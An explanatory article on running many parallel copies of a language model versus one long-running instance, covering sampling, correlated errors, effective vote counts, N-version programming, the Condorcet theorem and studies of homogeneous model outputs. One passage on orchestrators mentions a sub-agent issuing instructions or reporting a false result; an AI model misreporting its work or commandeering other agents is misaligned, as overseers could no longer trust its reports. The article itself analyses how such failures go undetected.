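# Many parallel AI instances or one long-running instance: variety, shared errors and detection of failure

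## What it means to run many copies or one continuing instance

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One model can run many times at once, and each run is called an instance, or copy. A user can give the same task to several parallel instances, none of which reads what the others write, as when someone types a question into ten new chat windows. The user can instead give the task to one long-running instance, which carries its own history forward, in full or in summary, through many steps or attempts, as when someone asks a question ten times in one window. The choice affects how alike the answers are, how often their mistakes coincide, and whether anyone looking at the answers could tell that something had gone wrong.

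### Weights, context and sampling

What an instance writes depends on its weights, its context and chance. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. They don't change in ordinary use, and every copy of a model has the same weights, so all copies share any flaws from training. Each instance has its own context, which is the text it can draw on as it writes, including instructions, earlier work, tool results and its own previous answers. Windows on Theory's blog essay *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) adds that many instances run only briefly, working on one subtask without information about how it fits into the larger job.

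Sampling introduces chance into a model's output. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T). If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The highest-scoring token's probability rises to 87 per cent at T = 0.5 and falls to 51 per cent at T = 2. As T approaches zero, that token is chosen every time, although tiny numerical differences between runs can still change the choice when the top scores are nearly equal.

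Each sampled token joins the context and shifts the probabilities of everything after it, so two copies given the same prompt soon produce different texts. If they pick the same token 98 times in 100, the chance that their texts still match after 200 tokens is 0.98 to the power of 200, or just under 2 per cent. Most of these differences only change the wording. Occasionally one changes the approach, for example when one copy tries to prove a claim directly and the other looks for a counterexample, and the copies may then reach different answers.

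### Two ways to draw several answers

Write P(y | task) for the probability that the model produces answer y with only the task in its context. The two arrangements then look like this:

- Parallel instances: answer n comes from P(y | task).
- Long-running instance: answer n comes from P(y | task, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁), where y₁ to yₙ₋₁ are the earlier answers.

When many instances run in parallel, the hundredth answer has the same distribution as the first. Someone still has to choose among the answers, for example by majority vote or by running tests on each. When one instance keeps running, only its first answer has that distribution, because every later answer depends on what the instance has already written.

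*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes how models that reason at length before answering make successive attempts. On each attempt, the model writes a thinking trace and then a solution. Between attempts, the user adds a prompt such as "Please re-answer." What Gu and colleagues call auto-regressive sampling keeps all the earlier solutions in the context, while Markov sampling keeps only the latest. Because the thinking traces are very long, some systems delete them between attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 compresses them into summaries.

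In principle, a long-running instance can do everything that parallel copies can. It could ignore its earlier answers, which would reproduce parallel sampling exactly, or use them to avoid a dead end. Real models may not use their history well, as an example from Gu and colleagues shows. They gave the model Qwen3-14B a problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. The problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000, where N is the number of ordered triples of positive integers, none above 3⁶, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. The correct answer is 735. On its seventh attempt, the model assumed that the sums of cubes were spread evenly over all possible remainders on division by 3⁷. That gave N as 3¹¹, or 177,147, and an answer of 147. On its eighth attempt, with the earlier ones in its context, it made the same argument in nearly the same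 words and again answered 147.

The repetition has two possible causes. The weights may favour that shortcut, in which case a fresh copy would tend to take it too. Or the text of the seventh attempt may have influenced the eighth. One context cannot show which cause is right, but a batch of parallel copies could. If most of them also answered 147, the weights would be the more likely cause.

### Two meanings of "independent"

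People often call the answers of parallel copies independent, which can mean two things. The first is that, for a fixed task, one copy's answer gives no information about another's. Parallel copies meet this condition by construction, so the probability of any pair of answers is P(y₁ | task) × P(y₂ | task). The second is that, across a range of tasks, one copy's failure on a task does not make another copy's failure on it more likely. This is generally false for copies of one model, because they share weights and so tend to fail on the same tasks.

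Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the risks of relying on many similar AI systems, begins with the practice of having three engineers check a bridge. Suppose the three work in separate rooms but use the same handbook, which overstates the strength of one grade of steel. Their arithmetic mistakes are unrelated, so comparing their calculations will catch most of them. But all three will approve every bridge built with that steel, even though it should fail inspection, because working separately doesn't correct the error in the handbook.

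Suppose each copy of a model is wrong 2 per cent of the time on 90 tasks out of 100, and 90 per cent of the time on the other ten, giving an overall error rate of 10.8 per cent. If two copies failed independently across the whole set, both would be wrong on about 1.2 per cent of tasks. Instead, both are wrong on 8.1 per cent, about seven times as many, even though they have not communicated. Nearly all of the excess comes from the ten hard tasks, where most of the error is shared. Averaging over copies can remove error that varies from sample to sample, but it cannot remove shared error.

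A long-running instance lacks independence in both senses. It has the same weights throughout, and each answer also depends on the ones before it.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends its Claude models to have, gives the repetition of errors as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own initiative if it finds evidence of fraud during a task. Anthropic argues that because Claude operates at scale, its errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct than one person's. In a separate passage, the company asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices".

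The remark about policies concerns users who send the same words with different intentions, but it applies equally to copies of the model. If the model has a 3 per cent chance of mishandling a certain message, about 30 of 1,000 copies will mishandle it. If it mishandles the message every time, all 1,000 will, and a second copy checking the first would probably miss the error. These passages are arguments about Claude's situation, not measurements, so experiments are needed to find out how closely the copies' errors coincide in practice.

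### Variety, shared error and detection

Three properties of a set of answers are easy to confuse. Homogeneity is how similar the outputs are, whether or not they are right. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the errors of two answerers coincide over a set of tasks, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Detectability is whether someone who has the outputs but not the correct answer could notice a failure.

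Five parallel copies could answer the problem of the triples in different styles and still make the same mistake. One writes numbered steps, another a dense paragraph, and a third includes a worked example, but all five take the same shortcut to 147. A vote among them would be unanimous for a wrong answer. If the same copies are asked for 17 × 23, they may return five identical lines ending in 391, which is correct despite the lack of variety.

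Now suppose the copies fail on the triples with five different numbers. If answers count only as right or wrong, this is the same joint failure as when they all said 147. But the disagreement reveals the failure, because at most one of five different numbers can be correct. A high error correlation is therefore most dangerous when the wrong answers also match. Gradient Institute describes the result as a failure that looks like corroboration, in which every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence and none raises a problem. Matching errors also limit the use of self-consistency as a warning signal, since that method samples a model several times and takes the most common answer.

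A long-running instance produces few independent answers to compare. If its eighth answer agrees with its seventh, that is only weak evidence that they are correct, because the model had the seventh in its context when it wrote the eighth. However, the run also leaves a record of the order of the steps, the results of any tests and the points at which the work changed direction. A reviewer can search this record for the place where the work went wrong. This takes more effort than comparing the final answers of five copies, but it can expose a mistake that all five would have made.

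### Arrangements in between

Most practical systems mix the two arrangements, and the useful thing to ask of each is what enters an instance's context besides the task.

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary when the context fills up, so the next answer comes from P(y | task, summary). A summary tends to keep conclusions and drop the working behind them. If it records a wrong result as settled, later steps inherit the result without the working that might have exposed it. But a false start that the summary leaves out can no longer affect later steps. A periodic restart ends the old instance and begins a new one from the task and whatever notes or files remain. This removes the old conversation, but errors in the notes or files can still carry over.

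Shared files can also connect copies that run side by side. Once two copies have read the same file, and its contents could have been different, their answers are no longer independent even on a single fixed task, because one wrong line can mislead both.

In another common design, one instance, the orchestrator, draws up a plan and assigns pieces of the work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent draws its answer from P(y | subtask, plan), so a mistake in the plan reaches all of them, on top of any mistake they share through their weights. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an orchestrating Claude acts as a customer or user towards its sub-agents and should treat what they send back as information, not orders. This gives some protection against a sub-agent that starts issuing instructions, but less against one that reports a false result in the expected way. The narrow view that Windows on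 Theory describes also matters here, because a sub-agent with only its own subtask in context is badly placed to spot a flaw in the overall plan.

Konrad's *How we built 58 numpy stubs in 40 hours* describes one such job from May 2026, which produced 58 small pieces of code for numerical computing. A single orchestrator session, with one continuing context, directed 58 throwaway worker sessions in 12 waves over about 41 hours. The person in charge could still correct course between waves, and two prompts in the middle of the build changed the working procedure.

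OpenAI used many parallel agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once and reached its solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on the problem took roughly 130 billion output tokens, which a single instance writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce.

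Agents could send messages within their own group, and those working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million. OpenAI's staff also added variety deliberately rather than relying on random sampling alone. They gave separate groups different versions of the problem, some calling for a proof that the flow always stays smooth and others for a disproof, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, and the staff put that result into the prompts of agents they moved from other problems. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. This sharing gave groups with different assignments a good deal of common context.

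The answer was a disproof, so a group of agents that had worked only on the smooth versions would have been pushing towards the opposite conclusion. OpenAI reports no comparison run with isolated agents or with one continuing agent, so the case shows that the mixture can work but not how much the messages, the varied assignments or the number of agents contributed. Another OpenAI model, GPT‑6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step by fixed rules. Those rules do not depend on the weights that the agents shared, so OpenAI did not have to rely on agreement among agents for the final check.

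## The mathematics of shared and separate error

People who run several copies of a model usually combine the answers by averaging them or taking the majority. How much accuracy this adds depends on how strongly the copies' errors are correlated. Statisticians and software engineers worked out most of the relevant formulas decades before language models existed, while studying juries, surveys and safety-critical programs. The formulas apply to copies of a model with little change.

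### What an average removes

Numerical estimates are the easiest case. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested language models on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too low has an error of −1, and wrote the error of sample k on task j as a sum:

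- error = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's overall bias, its average error across all tasks. The shared error cⱼ is the additional error on task j that is the same for every copy. The residual uⱼₖ is specific to one sample. By definition, the shared errors average to zero over the tasks, and the residuals average to zero over all the samples the model could give on a task.

Now take the mean of N copies' answers to task j. Every copy's error contains the same μ and the same cⱼ, so the error of the mean is

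- μ + cⱼ + (uⱼ₁ + … + uⱼₙ)/N

Only the last term depends on N. If the residuals have variance B and are unrelated between copies, their mean has variance B/N. Write A for the variance of cⱼ across tasks. The cross terms average to zero, and the expected squared error of the mean is

- μ² + A + B/N

Ten copies cut the last term to a tenth, but no number of copies brings the total below μ² + A.

Suppose the true answer to a question is one billion and, in base-10 logarithms, the model has an overall bias of +0.2 and a shared error of −1.2 on this question. Its answers then centre on 100 million. If three copies answer 60 million, 100 million and 170 million, averaging the logarithms gives about 101 million. Averaging has cancelled the scatter, but the result is still about a tenth of the true value. The average of a thousand copies would be even closer to 100 million, and anyone who judged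 accuracy by the spread would trust the wrong figure more.

Taking the median doesn't remove the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that this error passes unchanged through any rule for which adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the output, including the mean, the median and the trimmed mean. Reducing the error below the floor requires something besides the answers, such as a correction learned from tasks with known solutions, or a change to the copies themselves.

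### Correlation and the effective number of votes

The errors of two copies on the same task both contain cⱼ, so over a set of tasks their covariance is A. Each copy's error has variance A + B. The error correlation is therefore

- ρ = A/(A + B)

The variance of a mean over N copies, A + B/N, equals (A + B)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. A mean over n unrelated answerers of the same quality would have variance (A + B)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

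- n_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. As N grows, n_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, ten copies count as 5.3 independent answerers and 100 copies as 9.2, with a ceiling of 10. At ρ = 0.64, ten copies count as 1.48 and 100 as 1.55, with a ceiling of 1.56, so the last 90 copies add almost nothing. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a median ρ of 0.906 between samples of the same model, which puts the ceiling at about 1.1.

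For copies of one model, every pair has the same correlation. In panels of different models, the correlation varies from pair to pair, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the average over all pairs. As a check, Kohli divided the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which doesn't assume equal correlations, and got nearly the same result.

ρ describes a model on a particular set of tasks, and it will be lower for a set on which the model errs in much the same way throughout than for a mixed set. It also falls when the answers get noisier, even if the shared error stays the same. For example, a model with no overall bias, A = 4 and B = 1 has ρ = 0.8. Raising the temperature until B = 4 lowers ρ to 0.5 and raises the ceiling on n_eff from 1.25 to 2, so the copies look more independent. But the floor on the squared error is still 4, and the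 squared error of a single answer has risen from 5 to 8. For this reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič credit a change with reducing shared error only if A falls and the group's answer improves.

### Answers that are only right or wrong

In many tasks, a result is either right or wrong, as when a program passes or fails its tests. Engineers encountered the problem of shared error for such tasks in N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Several versions were expensive to write, so interest was mostly limited to safety-critical systems, but language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with the idea again.

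Eckhardt and Lee (1985) introduced the standard model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. The model starts with the population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input, θ is the share of that population that fails on it. The model treats each version as an independent random draw from the population. This is an idealisation for human teams, but it accurately describes sampling parallel copies of a language model, where θ is the probability that a fresh copy fails on the task.

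On a task with failure rate θ, two copies both fail with probability θ × θ. Averaging over tasks gives the mean of θ², which is always the square of the mean plus the variance:

- P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the first term, which is too low by the variance. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent across inputs only if θ is constant, apart from inputs that never arise in use. They illustrated the result with two coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of the 25 per cent expected under independence.

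A low failure rate therefore does not show that copies fail independently. Copies that almost never fail are not independent if they all fail on the same few tasks, whereas copies that fail half the time on every task are. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example of rare but shared failures. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of demands, so two independent programs would fail together about 3 times in 100,000. In the example they fail together 370 times in 100,000, because nearly all the failures come from two rare demands that most of the programs get wrong.

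The earlier example of easy and hard tasks, with slightly different numbers, shows how this affects a vote. In this version, each copy fails 2 per cent of the time on the easy tasks, which make up 90 per cent of the total, and 82 per cent of the time on the hard ones.

- Mean failure rate: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10
- Both copies fail: 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676
- Variance of θ: 0.0676 − 0.10² = 0.0576

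Two copies fail together 6.76 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were independent. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, each copy's error has variance 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the covariance between the two errors is 0.0676 − 0.01 = 0.0576. The correlation is therefore ρ = 0.0576/0.09 = 0.64.

Littlewood and colleagues also express the result as a conditional probability. Once one copy has failed, the chance that another fails on the same task is the mean failure rate plus the ratio of the variance to the mean. Here that is 0.10 + 0.576, or 67.6 per cent. The first failure is evidence that the task is hard, since 82 per cent of all failures occur on the hard tasks, but it has no effect on the second copy.

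The table below shows how often a majority of the copies is wrong, and how often every copy is wrong.

| Copies | Majority wrong | Majority wrong if independent | Every copy wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 11 | 9.9% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Very many | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Three copies do slightly better than one, but the vote gets worse as more are added. Voting amplifies whichever result, right or wrong, is more likely for a single copy. An easy task goes from 98 per cent right to almost always right, but a hard task goes from 82 per cent wrong to almost always wrong. Easy tasks have little error to remove, so the losses on hard tasks soon outweigh the gains. The value of n_eff keeps rising towards 1.56 even as the vote gets worse, because it measures how precisely the copies reveal the model's failure rate on a task,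 and knowing that rate more precisely doesn't improve the answer.

The last column is much more encouraging. Each copy still has an 18 per cent chance of being right on a hard task, so with 11 copies at least one is right on 98.9 per cent of all tasks. Counting votes is not enough to pick out that correct answer, so the user needs a reliable way to recognise it, such as a complete set of tests.

In these figures, a vote counts as wrong whenever most of the copies are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee used the same rule, even when the wrong outputs differ and the failure would be visible. They argued that some critical systems have no safe state to fall back on, so a detected failure still counts as a failure.

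They had no data on how θ varies in practice, so they tried several distributions. In one that they thought plausible for real software, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions reduce the system's failure probability about a hundredfold, while the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five that the formula predicts. Voting can therefore be well worth using when few inputs make most versions fail, even though it helps far less than it would if failures were independent.

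### The Condorcet jury theorem

The idea that a large enough vote must be right comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority, and exactly one option is correct. The theorem has two premises:

- Each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, and it is above one half.
- Given which option is correct, the votes are independent.

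It follows that a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) show that if each voter is right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 100,000 is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

The independence premise is the one that fails, as it did for the engineers who worked in separate rooms from the same faulty handbook. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a panel of economists who predict recessions without communicating, but read the same figures and rely on the same theories. Their votes are independent only if we hold fixed every common cause as well as the correct answer. Copies of a model share their weights and prompt, which are common causes of their answers.

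Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore state a new theorem. It assumes that votes are independent given the whole problem, and it allows voters to be better than chance on some problems and worse on others. The accuracy of a very large group approaches the share of problems on which a single voter is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which a voter is equally likely to be right or wrong. If 80 per cent of the problems the economists face are easy and 20 per cent are difficult, a huge panel of them is right 80 per cent of the time. The same rule gives 90 per cent in the worked example above.

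Larger groups are still guaranteed to do at least as well as smaller ones if, for any distance d, a voter is also at least as likely to meet a problem with a success rate of ½ + d as one with a success rate of ½ − d. Eckhardt and Lee had already found essentially the same condition, stated in terms of failure rates, for a vote among programs to be at least as good as one program on average. The worked example violates this condition, because a success rate of 18 per cent occurs on a tenth of the tasks and one of 82 per cent never occurs.

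Violations can make a large group less accurate than a single voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who are right 99 per cent of the time on half of all problems and 49 per cent of the time on the rest. One such voter is right 74 per cent of the time overall, but a very large group is right only about half the time, because it gets almost every problem wrong when its members are slightly less accurate than a coin toss.

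### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

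The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and these shared faults tended to be obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer overlooked one of these cases. Because their programs used different algorithms, the same oversight made one fail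 231 times and another only 37 times, but whenever the second failed, the first did too. Programs from both universities were involved in the common failures, so being taught at the same university does not explain them. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that difficulty varies with the input.

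The experiment covered one application, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result also weakens the case for redundancy less than people often assume. Littlewood and colleagues report that Knight and Leveson examined every group of three from the 27 programs and found that a two-out-of-three vote was, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single program, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

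All 27 students worked from one specification in one programming language. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams write by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure rates under the two methods, then

- P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

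The covariance equals the variance from before when the methods are identical, but it can be smaller when they differ, and even negative if one method tends to succeed where the other fails. If the model in the worked example is paired with another that has the same failure rates but a different 10 per cent of hard tasks, both fail together only 0.36 per cent of the time, which is less often than if they failed independently. This is the mathematical case for adding a second model, although the benefit depends on where that model fails. Littlewood and colleagues found no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and warned that a partner with very different weaknesses can still make a worse pair if it is much less reliable overall.

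### Successive attempts as a correlated chain

A long-running instance that answers the same question 100 times also produces 100 answers to average, but each depends on the ones before it. The simplest model of such a sequence is a first-order autoregressive process. Each residual equals r times the previous one plus fresh noise, where r is the correlation between neighbouring attempts (the lag-one correlation). Attempts k steps apart then have a correlation of r to the power k. If r is 0.8, attempts ten steps apart have a correlation of about 0.11.

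Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, gives the general formula, which physicists and meteorologists use for repeated measurements. With ρₖ as the correlation between attempts k steps apart, and the sum running from k = 1 to N − 1,

- n_eff = N/(1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/N) ρₖ)

For a chain much longer than the range of its correlations, the factor (1 − k/N) is close to 1 wherever it matters. The powers of r then add up to r/(1 − r), which leaves

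- n_eff ≈ N(1 − r)/(1 + r)

At r = 0.8, 100 attempts have the averaging power of about 11 independent ones by the approximation, or 11.6 by the full sum. The approximation is poor for short runs. For ten attempts it gives 1.1, while the full sum gives 1.8. Keeping only every tenth of the 100 answers leaves ten that are nearly independent of each other, but they count as about eight independent answers, fewer than the full 100 did.

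Under this formula, n_eff has no ceiling, because the correlation fades as attempts get further apart. But the formula applies only to the residuals on a single task. The instance has the same weights throughout, so in this model every attempt also contains μ and cⱼ, and the expected squared error of the average is μ² + A + B/n_eff. With no overall bias, ρ = 0.64 and a squared error of 1 for a single answer, averaging 100 parallel copies reduces the error to 0.644, and averaging 100 chained attempts at r = 0.8 reduces it to 0.672. Both are close to the floor of 0.64. Where shared error dominates, chaining the attempts raises the error only slightly, because averaging can reduce only the smaller, unshared part.

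The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same mean and variance, as repeated readings from a stable instrument would. When a model reads its own earlier answers, the mean or variance of its later attempts can be higher or lower.

A long-running instance may correct itself. In the earlier example, the true answer is one billion and the model's answers centre on 100 million. If the instance halved its error in orders of magnitude each time it reread and revised its work, three revisions would take its answer from 100 million to about 750 million. The answers of parallel copies would still centre on 100 million, however many copies there were. In this case revision reduces the shared error itself, and the last answer is better than the average of all the attempts, because the early attempts lower that average.

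A long-running instance may also lock into one answer. If the first copy in the earlier example had continued in the same context and kept repeating its answer of 60 million, the correlation between attempts would never fade, and 100 attempts would be worth exactly one. An instance can also revise a right answer into a wrong one, and some revision processes end in an attractor, a set of answers that they rarely leave.

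The correlation can even be negative. *Effective sample size*, from the manual for the statistical modelling program Stan, notes that when successive draws tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean, their average can be more precise than that of independent draws. At r = −0.2, 100 attempts count as about 150 independent ones. An instance told to try something different each time might behave like this, but its average would only be a more precise estimate of the chain's own mean, which may be far from the truth.

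People show a version of the same effect. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second guess at each question, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, so the two did not share all of their error. Asking the same person again immediately gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking somebody else, and waiting three weeks raised this to about a third. A registered replication by Steegen et al. (2014) found the benefit again after both delays.

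Averaging two equally good guesses removes a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two strangers' errors had a correlation of 0.5. An immediate second guess from the same person gave a tenth of the benefit of a stranger's guess, which would correspond to a correlation of 0.95. After three weeks, a second guess gave a third of the benefit, which would correspond to about 0.83. The delay presumably helped because people had partly forgotten their first guess, much as a fresh copy of a model has no record of an earlier attempt.

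## How similar the answers of parallel copies are

The formulas for shared error apply only when there is a correct answer. A request for a slogan, a story or a list of research ideas has many acceptable answers, and people usually give it to several copies to get varied ideas. How much variety they get depends partly on what counts as a different answer, and the common measures can give conflicting results for the same set of texts.

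### Measuring similarity

The most widely used measure of similarity relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the directions match and near 0 for unrelated texts. Researchers average this over all pairs of answers to a prompt. The calculation is fast enough to run on hundreds of thousands of texts, but the cosine also rises when two texts share a topic, format or tone, so two different ideas can get a high score. It falls when a model writes gibberish, so a malfunction can be mistaken for variety.

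Measures of wording count the words or fragments that answers share. They need no embedding model, but they miss ideas repeated in different words. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories a model wrote before and after post-training. Variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20 (higher means more varied on both scales).

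A third approach labels the idea in each answer and counts the labels. A plain count gives an idea that appears once the same weight as one that appears 50 times, so researchers often use entropy instead. If pᵢ is the share of answers with idea i, then

- entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
- effective number of ideas = exp(H)

Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. Suppose ten copies each write a metaphor for time. If eight choose a river, one a thief and one a weaver, the effective number is 1.9. If five choose a river and five a weaver, it is 2.0, almost the same, although the first set has one dominant idea and the second has two equally common ones.

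The collision probability is the chance that two answers drawn at random share an idea. It separates these cases better, at 62 per cent for the first set and 44 per cent for the second. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) applies it to names, which can be compared without interpretation. Across 20 models writing stories without special measures, two characters drawn at random shared a first name 7.3 per cent of the time on average.

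For most content, the measured similarity of answers depends on how finely the researcher chooses to divide the ideas. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) took ten answers to each of 790 factual questions. All ten fell into a single group for 40 per cent of the questions when Liu grouped answers by overlap in wording, and for 79 per cent when Liu grouped them by embeddings.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

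The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, chose 100 and gave them to more than 70 models, of which the main paper covers 25. Each model answered each prompt 50 times in separate contexts, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. A top-p of 0.9 limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability.

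Answers from the same model were very close, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page, though both come from one developer and probably share much of their training.

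For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues also picked the 50 answers out of 1,250 that were most similar to each other and looked at which models they came from. On average, the 50 came from about eight models. They would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct style and ideas. In the paper's main example, a request for a metaphor about time, a two-dimensional plot of the answers showed two groups, one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

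### What survived a reanalysis

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor task with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, again taking 50 answers from each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. Many other images appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because 132 answers offered a choice of several metaphors.

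The answers therefore formed one dominant idea with a long tail, rather than the two clusters Jiang and colleagues had described. The same pattern held in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, where the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. The two-dimensional plot had hidden the tail. In the new data, such a plot captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in the embeddings.

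The answers are still not diverse after the correction. Among the 617 new answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river, so two drawn at random would both use it about 72 per cent of the time. But the ordinary prompt already produces some alternatives, and ten answers drawn from this mixed pool would include at least one without a river about 80 per cent of the time. Ten copies of one model could do worse, because Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether every model produces the less common metaphors at the same rate. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

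Their second criticism was about the similarity scale. Jiang and colleagues had noted that answers to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme. They offered this range as a reference point rather than a matched baseline, and any writer who stays on topic would exceed it. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering method decided which ideas were different.

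In the original experiment, 61.2 per cent of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, which is evidence of real repetition, though the excess is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. The excess could also understate the difference between models and people, because models wrote all the answers in the pairs with different ideas, and any style that models share would make those answers more similar too.

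Answers from the same new model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the repetition that Jiang and colleagues measured had persisted. Neither study could show whether people's answers would be more varied. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a model that accurately reflected human habits would use the image often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

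### Comparison with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found human answers in OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with about three human answers, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. The average similarities were:

| Pair of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
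|---|---|
| Same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

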